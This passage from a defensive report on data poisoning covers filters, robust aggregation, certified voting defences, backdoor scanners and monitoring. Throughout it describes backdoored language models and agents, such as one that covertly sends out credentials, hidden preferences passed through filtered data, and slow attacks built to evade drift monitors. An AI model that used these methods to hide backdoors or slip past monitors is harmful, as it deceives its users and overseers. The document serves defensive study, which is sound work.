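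Removing duplicates too early can also prevent this comparison. NSA and its partners recommend removing duplicates from training data, including near-duplicates that differ only in formatting or small errors. This leaves only one copy of each picture and nothing to compare it with, so the developer needs to record which sites carried each picture first. Recognising copies is also difficult, because cryptographic hashes miss resized pictures and an attacker can imitate perceptual hashes.

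Requiring agreement also removes a lot of true information. Many family photographs, local news reports and pictures of rare plants exist on only one website. A rule that required each item to appear on three sites would favour advertisements, celebrity photographs and popular jokes, and would probably remove a larger share of the material in languages with few websites. It would also delay new information, since the first accurate report of an event is at first on only one site.

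Sensor networks can lose true information in the same way. A violent local storm may pass over a single rain gauge, whose reading will look like an error because the nearby gauges are dry. Software that automatically discards readings the other gauges don't support will discard the only warning of a flash flood. A forecaster could instead keep the reading, mark it as unconfirmed and check it against weather radar, which measures rain across the whole area independently of the gauge.

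## Can filtering and robust training limit the effect of poisoned data?

A developer who cannot tell which websites to trust can still examine the data and remove examples that look wrong before training. The developer can also choose a training method that limits how much any one example or contributor affects the model, so that some poisoned data can remain without changing the result.

### What filters catch

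Developers of large models already filter web data heavily, though mainly to improve its quality. The table lists four common methods.

| Filter | How it works | Poison it should catch | Poison it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Flags examples that differ statistically from the rest | Rare symbols, gibberish, captions that don't fit their pictures | Text that resembles the honest text around it |
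| Quality classifier | Scores each page by how closely it resembles well-written reference text | Spam and machine-made nonsense | Fluent falsehoods |
| Removal of duplicates | Keeps one copy of identical or nearly identical examples | One picture or text repeated a thousand times | The same false claim in a thousand different wordings |
| Source blocklist | Drops everything from listed websites | Known propaganda networks | New domains, lapsed domains with new owners, comments and edits on respectable sites |

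An imperfect filter can still be useful. Suppose a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents and 1% of honest ones. Losing 1% of the honest documents hardly matters at web scale, and an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training data has to publish 25,000. But an attacker who knows which filters a developer uses can run drafts through them and publish only those that pass.

The low pass rate that Graf and colleagues found for inserted comments is weak evidence that filters would stop a careful, well-written falsehood. The filters probably rejected most of the comments for being short or badly written, and would have rejected similar honest comments too.

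NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection and want developers to clean their data before every training run. But for large models trained on web data, they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods. They would like model providers to supply evidence that their filters work, such as test results.

### Poison that reads like ordinary text

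Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues found that the agent backdoor they planted generally worked better when the poisoned documents stated the false rule in ordinary prose than when they imitated conversations with an agent. A filter can search imitation conversations for the formatting markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The prose documents, such as a note about a routine software change, had no fixed format to search for. An AI model wrote these documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, so removing duplicates would probably have missed most of them.

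Each of the documents had to contain the attacker's command, so a filter could look for an unusual command that recurs in unrelated documents, although legitimate installation guides repeat commands too. A false claim about a medicine would be harder to catch this way because it doesn't need any fixed wording.

A 2025 study suggested that some poison might not be visible in the text. Alex Cloud and seven co-authors instructed a language model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model became more likely to name that animal as its favourite, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

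*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect was fragile. The effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) that saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. It was usually strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

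The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Cloud's team had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

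In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a more robust version with ordinary text. They instructed one model to answer everyday questions briefly while favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer in which a keyword search or an AI judge found a hint of the target. Models from other developers still came to favour the target after training on the remaining answers.

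The team tested 11 defences that work on the data. Two of them, a check for unusual word frequencies and an AI judge, caught every poisoned example in an older attack with a conspicuous trigger word. Against the new attack, neither caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they wrongly flagged clean answers. This was true even after the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. One answer the judge caught was a party supply list that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. Having another model reword every answer usually weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

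These attackers poisoned every example in most of the training sets, which few attackers could do on the open web. The effect also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, with 2,000 out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The result therefore applies mainly to developers who fine-tune on datasets uploaded by strangers.

### Limiting each contributor's influence

Robust aggregation reduces the effect of bad data without having to identify it. Each training example produces a gradient, which is used to adjust the model's parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients from many examples.

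Suppose five hospitals train a diagnostic model together through federated learning, in which each trains on its own patients' records and sends only its proposed adjustments to a central server. For one parameter, four hospitals propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker who controls the fifth proposes −50. The average is −9.16, so a single hospital has reversed the direction of training. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, is also 1.0. Whatever number the attacker proposes, the median will be between 1.0 and 1.1.

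This suits federated learning because the server never receives the patients' records and so cannot filter them. But it works only if most contributors are honest. An attacker who registers six fake hospitals alongside five real ones controls the median, so the organiser also needs to check who joins.

Honest contributors can look like attackers. If the fifth hospital treats children and its patients' records justify an adjustment of −3, taking the median will exclude that adjustment just as it would an attacker's. The model may then work badly for children.

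Robust aggregation is also weaker for models with many parameters. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studied two rules that treat each contributor's whole set of adjustments as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. The clipped mean shortens any arrow that exceeds a set length before averaging. The geometric median finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the arrowheads. Neither rule lets a minority of attackers dictate an individual training step. Hoang nevertheless proved that a minority can make training settle on a model of its choice if

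*D* ≥ 169 × *H*² ÷ *P*²

where *D* is the number of parameters, *H* the number of honest examples and *P* the number of poisoned ones. The proof covers linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model, and assumes that there is a great deal of honest data, spread evenly in all directions.

When a model has many parameters, the honest arrows point in almost unrelated directions and largely cancel out. If each arrow has length 1, their combined pull is at most about 13*H* ÷ √*D*. The poisoned examples can hold the model at the attacker's chosen settings if this pull is no greater than *P*. With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, this happens at about 1.7 million parameters, where √*D* is about 1,300 and the honest pull is at most about *H* ÷ 100, which equals *P*.

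In Hoang's simulations with a trimmed mean, two poisoned contributions among 5,002 seriously damaged a linear model. Hoang suspects, but has not proved, that neural networks have the same weakness, and expects that they would need more parameters to show it.

### A defence with a proof

A certified defence goes further, with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction. Much of the later work builds on Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method has three steps:

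1. Compute a number from each labelled example with a hash function, divide it by *k*, and use the remainder to assign the example to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For a new input, let every model vote and choose the answer with the most votes. If there is a tie, choose whichever answer comes first in a fixed list.

The hash matters because an example's part must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in rotation, inserting one near the start would move all the later ones to different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random choices in training. An attacker who adds or removes one example therefore changes only one part, which affects only one model and at most one vote.

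Suppose 1,000 models vote, 600 for answer A and 300 for answer B, with the other 100 votes spread over other answers. In the worst case, every vote the attacker changes moves from A to B, which reduces A's lead by two. After *r* changes, the lead is at least

600 − 300 − 2*r*

This is positive up to *r* = 149. With 150 changes, the vote could be 450 to 450, and A wins only if it comes before B in the list. In general, the number of changes that the prediction is certain to withstand is

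(*n*A − *n*B − *t*) ÷ 2, rounded down

where *n*A and *n*B are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and *t* is 1 if the runner-up comes first in the list and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so this prediction would withstand 75 altered examples, or 74 if B comes first.

The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like, and the developer doesn't need a clean dataset. If the dataset used gives a vote of 600 to 300, a clean version that differed by fewer than 150 examples would have given the same answer. This also applies to inputs that contain a trigger. The proof shows only that the poison didn't change the answer, which may still be incorrect.

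The drawback is that each of the 1,000 models learns from only about a thousandth of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The last column gives the number of examples an attacker could add or remove with half of the test pictures still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Dataset | Parts | Average examples per model | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
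|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None, as fewer than half were correct |

Twenty images of digits are enough to train a rough model, and voting among such models corrects many of their individual mistakes. Photographs are harder to learn, so splitting CIFAR-10 into more parts reduced both accuracy and protection against poisoning.

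The results were much better against an attacker who could change only the labels. Each model could then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.02%, and the prediction for the median test picture held with up to 392 labels changed. This method would suit a company that takes its own photographs and hires strangers to label them, but not one that collects pictures from the web.

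*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a model needs *n* clean examples to learn a task, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to *N* ÷ *n*. If this is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. Further large gains would have to come from models that need fewer examples.

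The basic proof still underestimates how much poisoning many models can withstand, because it assumes that one changed example can always flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, and gets stronger guarantees with fewer parts. The method covers only changed labels, and its exact calculation applies only to very wide neural networks.

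Other kinds of data are harder to split. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers linked items, such as research papers that cite each other. There were too few labels and links to divide into more than about ten parts when an attacker could alter both, so there was almost no guarantee against even one change.

### Guarantees for language models

Voting is more complicated for text because each token depends on the ones before it. If poisoned data changes the first token of an answer, a guarantee for the second token no longer applies if it assumed the original first token. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore have the models vote on one token at a time and continue from the winning token. Their method can guarantee either that the attacker cannot change the text at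 all or that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. The second guarantee is often enough, since a harmless change of wording rarely matters.

In the largest test, researchers split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing between software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median case, an attacker would have had to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running the copies at the same time would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

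The guarantees were weaker for longer answers. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models of one to four billion parameters on people's preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. If an attacker made nine changes, basic voting could guarantee that the first token stayed the same for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A better voting rule raised this to between 42% and 62%. Voting worked much better against an actual attack than it was guaranteed to. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, far more than any guarantee covered, the attack's highest success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% with voting.

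Certified guarantees exist for language models, but these apply only to fine-tuning data. All 500 copies of the tool-choosing agent started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could be present in every copy and make them all vote for the attacker's choice.

Extending the method to pretraining would force the developer to train much smaller models. Ten trillion tokens split into 500 parts would leave 20 billion for each model, which by the usual rule of thumb is enough for one billion parameters. Without splitting, the same data would be enough for a single model with 500 billion parameters. Even if all 500 small models agreed, they would protect against only about 250 poisoned documents.

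A developer could get more protection from the same number of parts by assigning whole websites to them instead of individual pages. An attacker with one website could then affect only one model, however many pages the site had. Hoang recommends grouping data by source for a similar reason. But an attacker can register hundreds of domains fairly cheaply, or plant text on hundreds of other people's sites.

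### Can a large model be both accurate and safe?

Some researchers think these difficulties are fundamental. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that large models trained on unverified contributions cannot be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning. They make three assumptions about such models:

- The models need text from huge numbers of unverified users, because there is too little verified text. The researchers estimate that a billion people write a hundred times more in a decade than all books contain.
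- High accuracy requires a very large number of parameters and the memorisation of much of the training data.
- Honest users differ greatly from one another. For example, they would complete the same sentence about politics in different ways.

Training has to combine the users' contributions, which the researchers compare to estimating an average when some of the numbers are false. Suppose ten users each report a number, and two of them are attackers. Eight users report −1 and two report 1. If the two who reported 1 are the attackers, the honest average is −1. If the attackers are among the other eight, the honest average is −0.5. Any method receives the same ten numbers in both cases and has to give the same estimate, so in one case the estimate will be wrong by at least 0.25. In general, no method can guarantee an error smaller than

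*f* ÷ (*N* − *f*) × Δ

where *f* of the *N* users are attackers and Δ is the largest size a contribution can have.

This limit exists because honest users disagree with each other, which lets attackers pass as an honest minority. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure if most users are honest and each supplies enough data of the same kind. Those conditions might be realistic for labelling pictures of traffic signs, where people mostly agree.

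The researchers expect Δ, the largest possible contribution, to grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters and one attacker per thousand users, they calculate a squared error of at least about a million. At that minimum, the error itself would be about 1,000, a thousandth of Δ, which would be about a million. A shift of that size might matter if an attacker aimed it well, but the theorem doesn't show that it would noticeably change the model's answers.

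There are other reasons to doubt the broad conclusion. The theorem shows that no training method is secure for every possible set of contributions, but a particular task, such as learning a language, may be easier than the worst case. Developers also don't necessarily want a model to reflect the average of everything people write, and they use post-training to steer it away from much of that writing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that fine-tuning provides few guarantees, and the agent backdoor that survived clean post-training supports this. Their proposed remedies include verifying contributors' identities, which means giving up the first assumption.

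The theorem also doesn't explain backdoors very well. The error it describes shrinks as the attackers' share of the data falls, and 250 documents are a negligible share of a web-scale dataset. Hoang's result has a similar limitation because it also depends on the ratio of poisoned to honest data. It isn't fully independent support, since Hoang co-wrote the 2022 paper. Together, the two papers make a good case that large models lack a general guarantee against poisoning, but they don't establish that every large model is easy to poison.

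### Adding more clean data

NSA and its partners recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. They say this works if the poisoned examples are few. One method they suggest is data augmentation, which creates slight variations of existing examples, such as a flipped copy of a photograph.

This advice conflicts with the best evidence on simple backdoors, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents whether they trained on a little clean text or a lot. The advice requires that the poisoned examples be few, but 250 documents already meet that condition. Augmentation could even make things worse. If the developer hasn't found the poisoned examples, the software will create variations of them too, so their number will grow while their share of the data stays the same.

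Clean data is more useful against poison whose effect depends on its share of the dataset. Examples include the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer* and the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured. False medical claims may be another.

Adding clean data in this way cannot help a model that has already finished training, according to NSA and its partners, but developers can train such a model further on trusted data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this worked quite well in some tests, though it requires more computing and more clean data. Training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but the agent backdoor survived, probably because the clean data did not contradict the false rule. To contradict the rule directly, the developer would first have to identify the trigger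 and then train on clean examples that contain it.

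## Can poisoning be found in a finished model?

The trigger is hard to identify because a backdoored model behaves normally without it. Many organisations that need to look for a backdoor also have only the finished model, because they downloaded it from a public site and never saw the training data.

### What ordinary tests miss

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, examples they kept out of training. If poisoning has made an image model worse at recognising things in general, its score on held-out pictures will fall. The National Academies committee therefore counts held-out tests as a defence against attacks that lower general performance.

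These tests miss a backdoor because the test examples don't contain the trigger. In the October 2026 agent experiment by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the clean one. They averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned agents got the first word of a command right in 67.2% of test tasks, and the clean agent in 64.6%.

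Even if a test happened to contain the trigger, the resulting error could go unnoticed in the average score, because one wrong answer in 10,000 questions lowers the score by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The committee considers testing every possible trigger intractable. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

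Benchmark scores occasionally hint at poisoning. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models. Average scores stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10%. TruthfulQA scores fell in models backdoored to stop refusing harmful requests and rose in models backdoored to speak negatively. A developer needs a clean model trained in the same way to notice such a shift, and somebody who downloaded a single model doesn't have one.

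### Reconstructing the trigger

Since nobody can try every trigger, a scanner has to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that does this by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

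1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The results often include memorised examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text, since a trigger should appear in many poisoned examples.
3. It puts each recurring string in front of a few ordinary questions and checks for signs of a trigger. The model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the question, and its answer becomes more predictable and unlike its normal answer.
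4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike or, for models that write code, at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

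In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) independently tested the released version of the scanner, unchanged, on two kinds of poisoned models. Some had ordinary triggers. Others were poisoned to insert a chosen name or sentence whenever they did a particular task, such as writing a short verse.

| Tested by | What the poisoned model does | Poisoned models found | Clean models flagged |
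|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Repeats a fixed phrase after a trigger | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Writes insecure code after a trigger | 5 of 6 | No separate figure |
| Sun and colleagues | Responds to an explicit trigger | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Sun and colleagues | Inserts biased text in one kind of task | 0 of 18 | 0 of 8 (the same models) |

The scanner missed all 18 models in the last row because they had no trigger to reconstruct. Its first step recovered fragments of the memorised biased text from every one of them, but the later steps depend on finding a trigger. For explicit triggers, the scanner detected two models out of four, which is much worse than Microsoft's own result, though four models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

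The false-alarm figures are also less certain than they look. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 13. A site that hosts a million models would need a far lower rate, since even 1% would mean thousands of false alarms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, so their results give little evidence about poison in a web crawl. The scanner might work less well there, because a model may train on each poisoned page only once, among billions of others. Memorisation varies even among fine-tuned models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poison.

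Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one component among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions to a company's model cannot use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

Other methods start from a behaviour that the defender fears and search for text that causes it. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods, which gradually adjust a text to make the behaviour more likely. None ever recovered the planted trigger, and instead they found jailbreaks, texts that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

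Trying about 24,000 random tokens along with the trigger worked better. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test shows only that a defender who tried it would often recognise it. On one model, the trigger's first place was meaningless because 97% of the random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour.

A trigger can also be a situation, such as a conversation taking place after a certain year, rather than a particular string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that sets it off. This worked on toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

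### Examining what happens inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a probe distinguished inputs that triggered a backdoor from inputs that did not, with an AUROC above 99%. The probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

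This result is impressive for monitoring a running model, but it doesn't find a backdoor in advance. The probe responds only when the input contains the trigger, so it detects nothing when a developer scans a finished model with ordinary questions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting when it takes effect as separate problems.

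False alarms matter too, because triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a million requests will produce about 10,000 false alarms and one correct detection.

Haselhorst and colleagues use activations to search a finished model for poisoning without knowing the trigger. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. They then give both models a much wider range of prompts and look for the prompts where their activations differ most.

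In one test, the backdoor's trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels. The difference between the two models was about 40 standard deviations above normal on prompts with the trigger, and about 3 on prompts that only came close to it. The second figure matters more to a defender, whose test prompts probably won't include the trigger but might well include a question about the novels.

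The method ranks prompts for a person to inspect and doesn't declare a model poisoned or clean, so it has no detection rate to compare with the scanner's. The researchers added some topics close to the trigger to the prompts by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such topics, which is plausible for famous novels but less so for a string of rare symbols.

Sun and colleagues found internal activations less useful for the kind of poisoning they studied. Their audit instead compares a fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its base model. It first finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then collects both models' answers to those tasks and looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

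The audit identified the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models, and wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Many of the attacks had barely worked. Of the 49 Qwen models that inserted the biased text at least 60% of the time, the second step detected 46 when the researchers specified the task to examine. But when the poisoned task was missing from the list of 141 tasks, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean.

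Comparing the final layer's activations with the base model's ranked the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models. Comparing outputs did so for 73, and measuring the changes in activations against those in clean fine-tuned models did so for all 108. But a developer who could train a clean model on the same tasks would have little reason to use the suspect one.

The audit also assumes that the base model is clean. If the poison came from a web crawl used in pretraining, both models would have learned it, and comparing them might not reveal it.

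### Tracing behaviour back to the data

A developer who has caught a model misbehaving will want to know which training examples caused the behaviour. The most direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears, but repeating this for billions of documents is infeasible.

Methods that need less computation use gradients to estimate which training examples caused the bad answer. The developer calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely, then looks for training examples that pushed the parameters in the same direction. These examples may not have caused the answer, because the estimate is approximate and harmless documents on the same subject may push the parameters in that direction too.

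Text that a model has memorised can help developers trace poisoned training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored models and compared each with the fine-tuning data, using numerical summaries of meaning. The training examples with the most close matches all contained the trigger. A developer could find the source of such examples in the provenance records and check everything else from it.

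All of these methods require the training data, which most people who download a model don't have. Gradient methods also need an example of the bad behaviour to start from, so they are better for investigating a backdoor than for discovering one.

### Removing a backdoor

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model on clean examples that contain it. This is a simple form of unlearning, which means training a model to lose a particular behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its trigger, so that a defender can use the trigger for unlearning.

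Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor when developers don't know the trigger. In 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that several standard methods failed to remove them. One was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This made the backdoors harder to detect, probably because the model learned to respond to the trigger more selectively.

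A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's activations directly to provoke the unwanted behaviour, so the developer doesn't need to find an input that causes it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this removed the behaviour more effectively in the models tested. The developer still has to decide which behaviour to provoke.

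Another approach is pruning, which deletes parts of the model in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested this on models with a backdoor that stops them refusing harmful requests. Deleting half of the attention heads, components that relate different parts of the text to each other, reduced the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%. Deleting half of another kind of component reduced it to 7%. Both deletions also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter.

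Pruning worked less well against backdoors that made the model negative. Deleting half of the components reduced the attack's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the model's general knowledge score also fell sharply. When the researchers deleted 90%, the attack succeeded more often, in 61% to 81% of cases, and the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

It is also hard to confirm that removal has worked. A developer who never found the trigger cannot test whether it still works, and one who found a trigger may have missed another. Retraining from scratch avoids this uncertainty only if the developer first removes all the poisoned data.

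### Watching a system in operation

The operator may be able to stop a hidden backdoor when it acts. Zhang and co-authors recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. The operator can confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. A rule that forbids the agent to run programs from unapproved addresses blocks the backdoor Zhang and co-authors describe, whatever its trigger is.

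To catch a backdoor, a monitor has to record what an agent does as well as what it writes. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that gives users the same visible answer with or without the trigger. When the trigger is present, the agent also makes a hidden call that sends out login credentials.

Other systems have no obviously forbidden action to block. A backdoored image model may give a wrong label, and a backdoored flood forecaster may wrongly predict a low river, but both outputs look normal. The National Academies committee recommends monitoring a system's performance while it runs, and wants testers to simulate a backdoor attack to see whether the monitor detects it. But measuring performance requires knowing the right answers. The operator of a flood forecaster gets them within hours or days, while the operator of a general chatbot may never learn which answers were wrong.

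### Attack or data drift?

When a monitor detects a change, the operator has to find the cause. NSA and its partners advise that gradual change is more likely to be data drift, and that abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. They reason that the world usually changes gradually, whereas intruders often want a large effect quickly. They recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, and comparing the statistical distribution of new data with that of the training data.

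The first difficulty is that harmless changes can also be abrupt. The guidance's example of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, would change every reading at once. A new sensor or a software update could do the same.

Suppose an operator sees 1,000 changes, of which 10 are attacks. If 9 of the attacks and 99 (10%) of the 990 harmless changes are abrupt, about 8% of the 108 abrupt changes are attacks, compared with only one of the 892 gradual changes. The operator therefore has good reason to investigate abrupt changes first, even though most of them are harmless.

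The rule also works only if attackers don't adapt to it. If nine of the ten attackers make gradual changes instead, attacks make up 1% of the abrupt changes and 1% of the gradual ones, so the operator can't use the speed of a change to tell whether it is an attack.

Slow attacks are quite feasible against sensors. An attacker could make a river gauge read one centimetre lower each week. An operator who compares each week with the previous month, and investigates differences of ten centimetres or more, would never notice. After a year the gauge would read 52 centimetres too low. Regular retraining makes this worse, because the model's baseline for a normal level falls along with the readings.

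The operator could instead compare new readings with a fixed reference period, and would notice the change after about ten weeks. Someone would then have to measure the river by another method to find out whether the gauge was wrong. But an attacker who tampers for a year gives others many more chances to notice than one who tampers for an afternoon.

Slowness can also be part of the backdoor itself. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes one that activates gradually, in stages.

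An attacker who acts only on rare inputs escapes the rule altogether. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and meets the trigger once a month. Its behaviour changes on that one task, but the day's failure rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, and the rate on other days doesn't change. If the trigger is ordinary text, the inputs look normal too. Drift statistics help keep a model accurate, but against this attacker the operator needs a check on each consequential action, such as a limit on which programs the agent may run.

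## What should be done at the point where outside data enters?

Ingestion comes near the start of the chain, whereas a limit on which programs an agent may run takes effect at the very end. At ingestion, an organisation can apply its own rules to outside data for the first time, before the data mixes with everything else it holds. Careful work at this point can establish where each item came from, which checks it passed and which models were trained on it, but not whether the data is true.

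### Two older models of integrity

Computer scientists worried about mixing good data with doubtful data long before machine learning became common. In 1977, Kenneth Biba described a model in which every program and every piece of data has an integrity level. A program may not change data above its level, and it may not read data below its level, because it could then carry errors upwards. In a hospital that followed this model, a program that handles anonymous web comments could read the official list of medicines but not edit it, and the program that prints prescriptions could not read the comments.

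Applied strictly, this rule would forbid a trusted training program to open a crawled page at all. Biba also described a looser rule, under which a program may read low-integrity data but drops to that level when it does. A model trained on a million inspected pictures and one crawled picture would then have the same integrity as the crawled picture, as would all its output. One reason to be this strict is that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them. The rule is also useful in practice, because an organisation that treats a model's output as low-integrity data will not let that output open a sluice gate or change a patient's record without a separate check.

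Biba's model gives doubtful data no regular way to rise to a higher level. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed one based on bookkeeping. They separated constrained data, whose integrity the system maintains, from unconstrained data, such as anything a clerk has just typed in. Only approved procedures may change constrained data, and only authorised people may run them. A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must turn each possible input into valid constrained data or reject it. The person who approves a procedure may not run it, and a log records every change.

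*Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge web page, explains that a company can check a stock list or ledger against its physical counterpart. For example, when a warehouse clerk enters a delivery of 40 crates, the company compares the entry with the order and can later count the crates.

A web crawl has no crates to count. If a person spent one minute on each of a billion documents and worked 2,000 hours a year, the job would take about 8,300 years. Sampling is quicker. If staff inspect *n* random items and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the share of bad items is below about

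3 ÷ *n*

To rule out 1,000 poisoned pictures among 400 million with that confidence, they would have to inspect 1.2 million. To rule out 250 poisoned documents among a billion, they would have to inspect 12 million. They would also have to recognise the poison, which is hard when each document looks harmless and the damage comes from the same association recurring in all of them.

An entry procedure for training data can therefore certify only that an item came from a recorded source and passed a list of checks on a given date. It has to grade the item rather than declare it valid. River gauges fit Clark and Wilson's model much better, because someone can check a reading by measuring the river.

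### The entry procedure

The following sequence adapts the two models to data that nobody can fully verify:

1. Record the source, the time and the person who chose it.
2. Quarantine the data in storage that no training job or live system can read.
3. Check it with hashes, signatures, filters and comparison between sources, as far as each applies.
4. Grade each item by confidence, taking account of its source as well as its test results.
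5. Sign and freeze a numbered version, after approval by someone other than the person who chose the source.
6. Restrict later changes, so that a correction creates a new version and leaves the old one intact.
7. Log which version each model learned from, and which earlier model it was built on.
8. Keep the means to roll back, including earlier data, earlier models and the training code.

Once the data is frozen, ordinary zero trust applies. The frozen version is a resource, a training job is a subject that requests read access to it, and an enforcement point controls that access.

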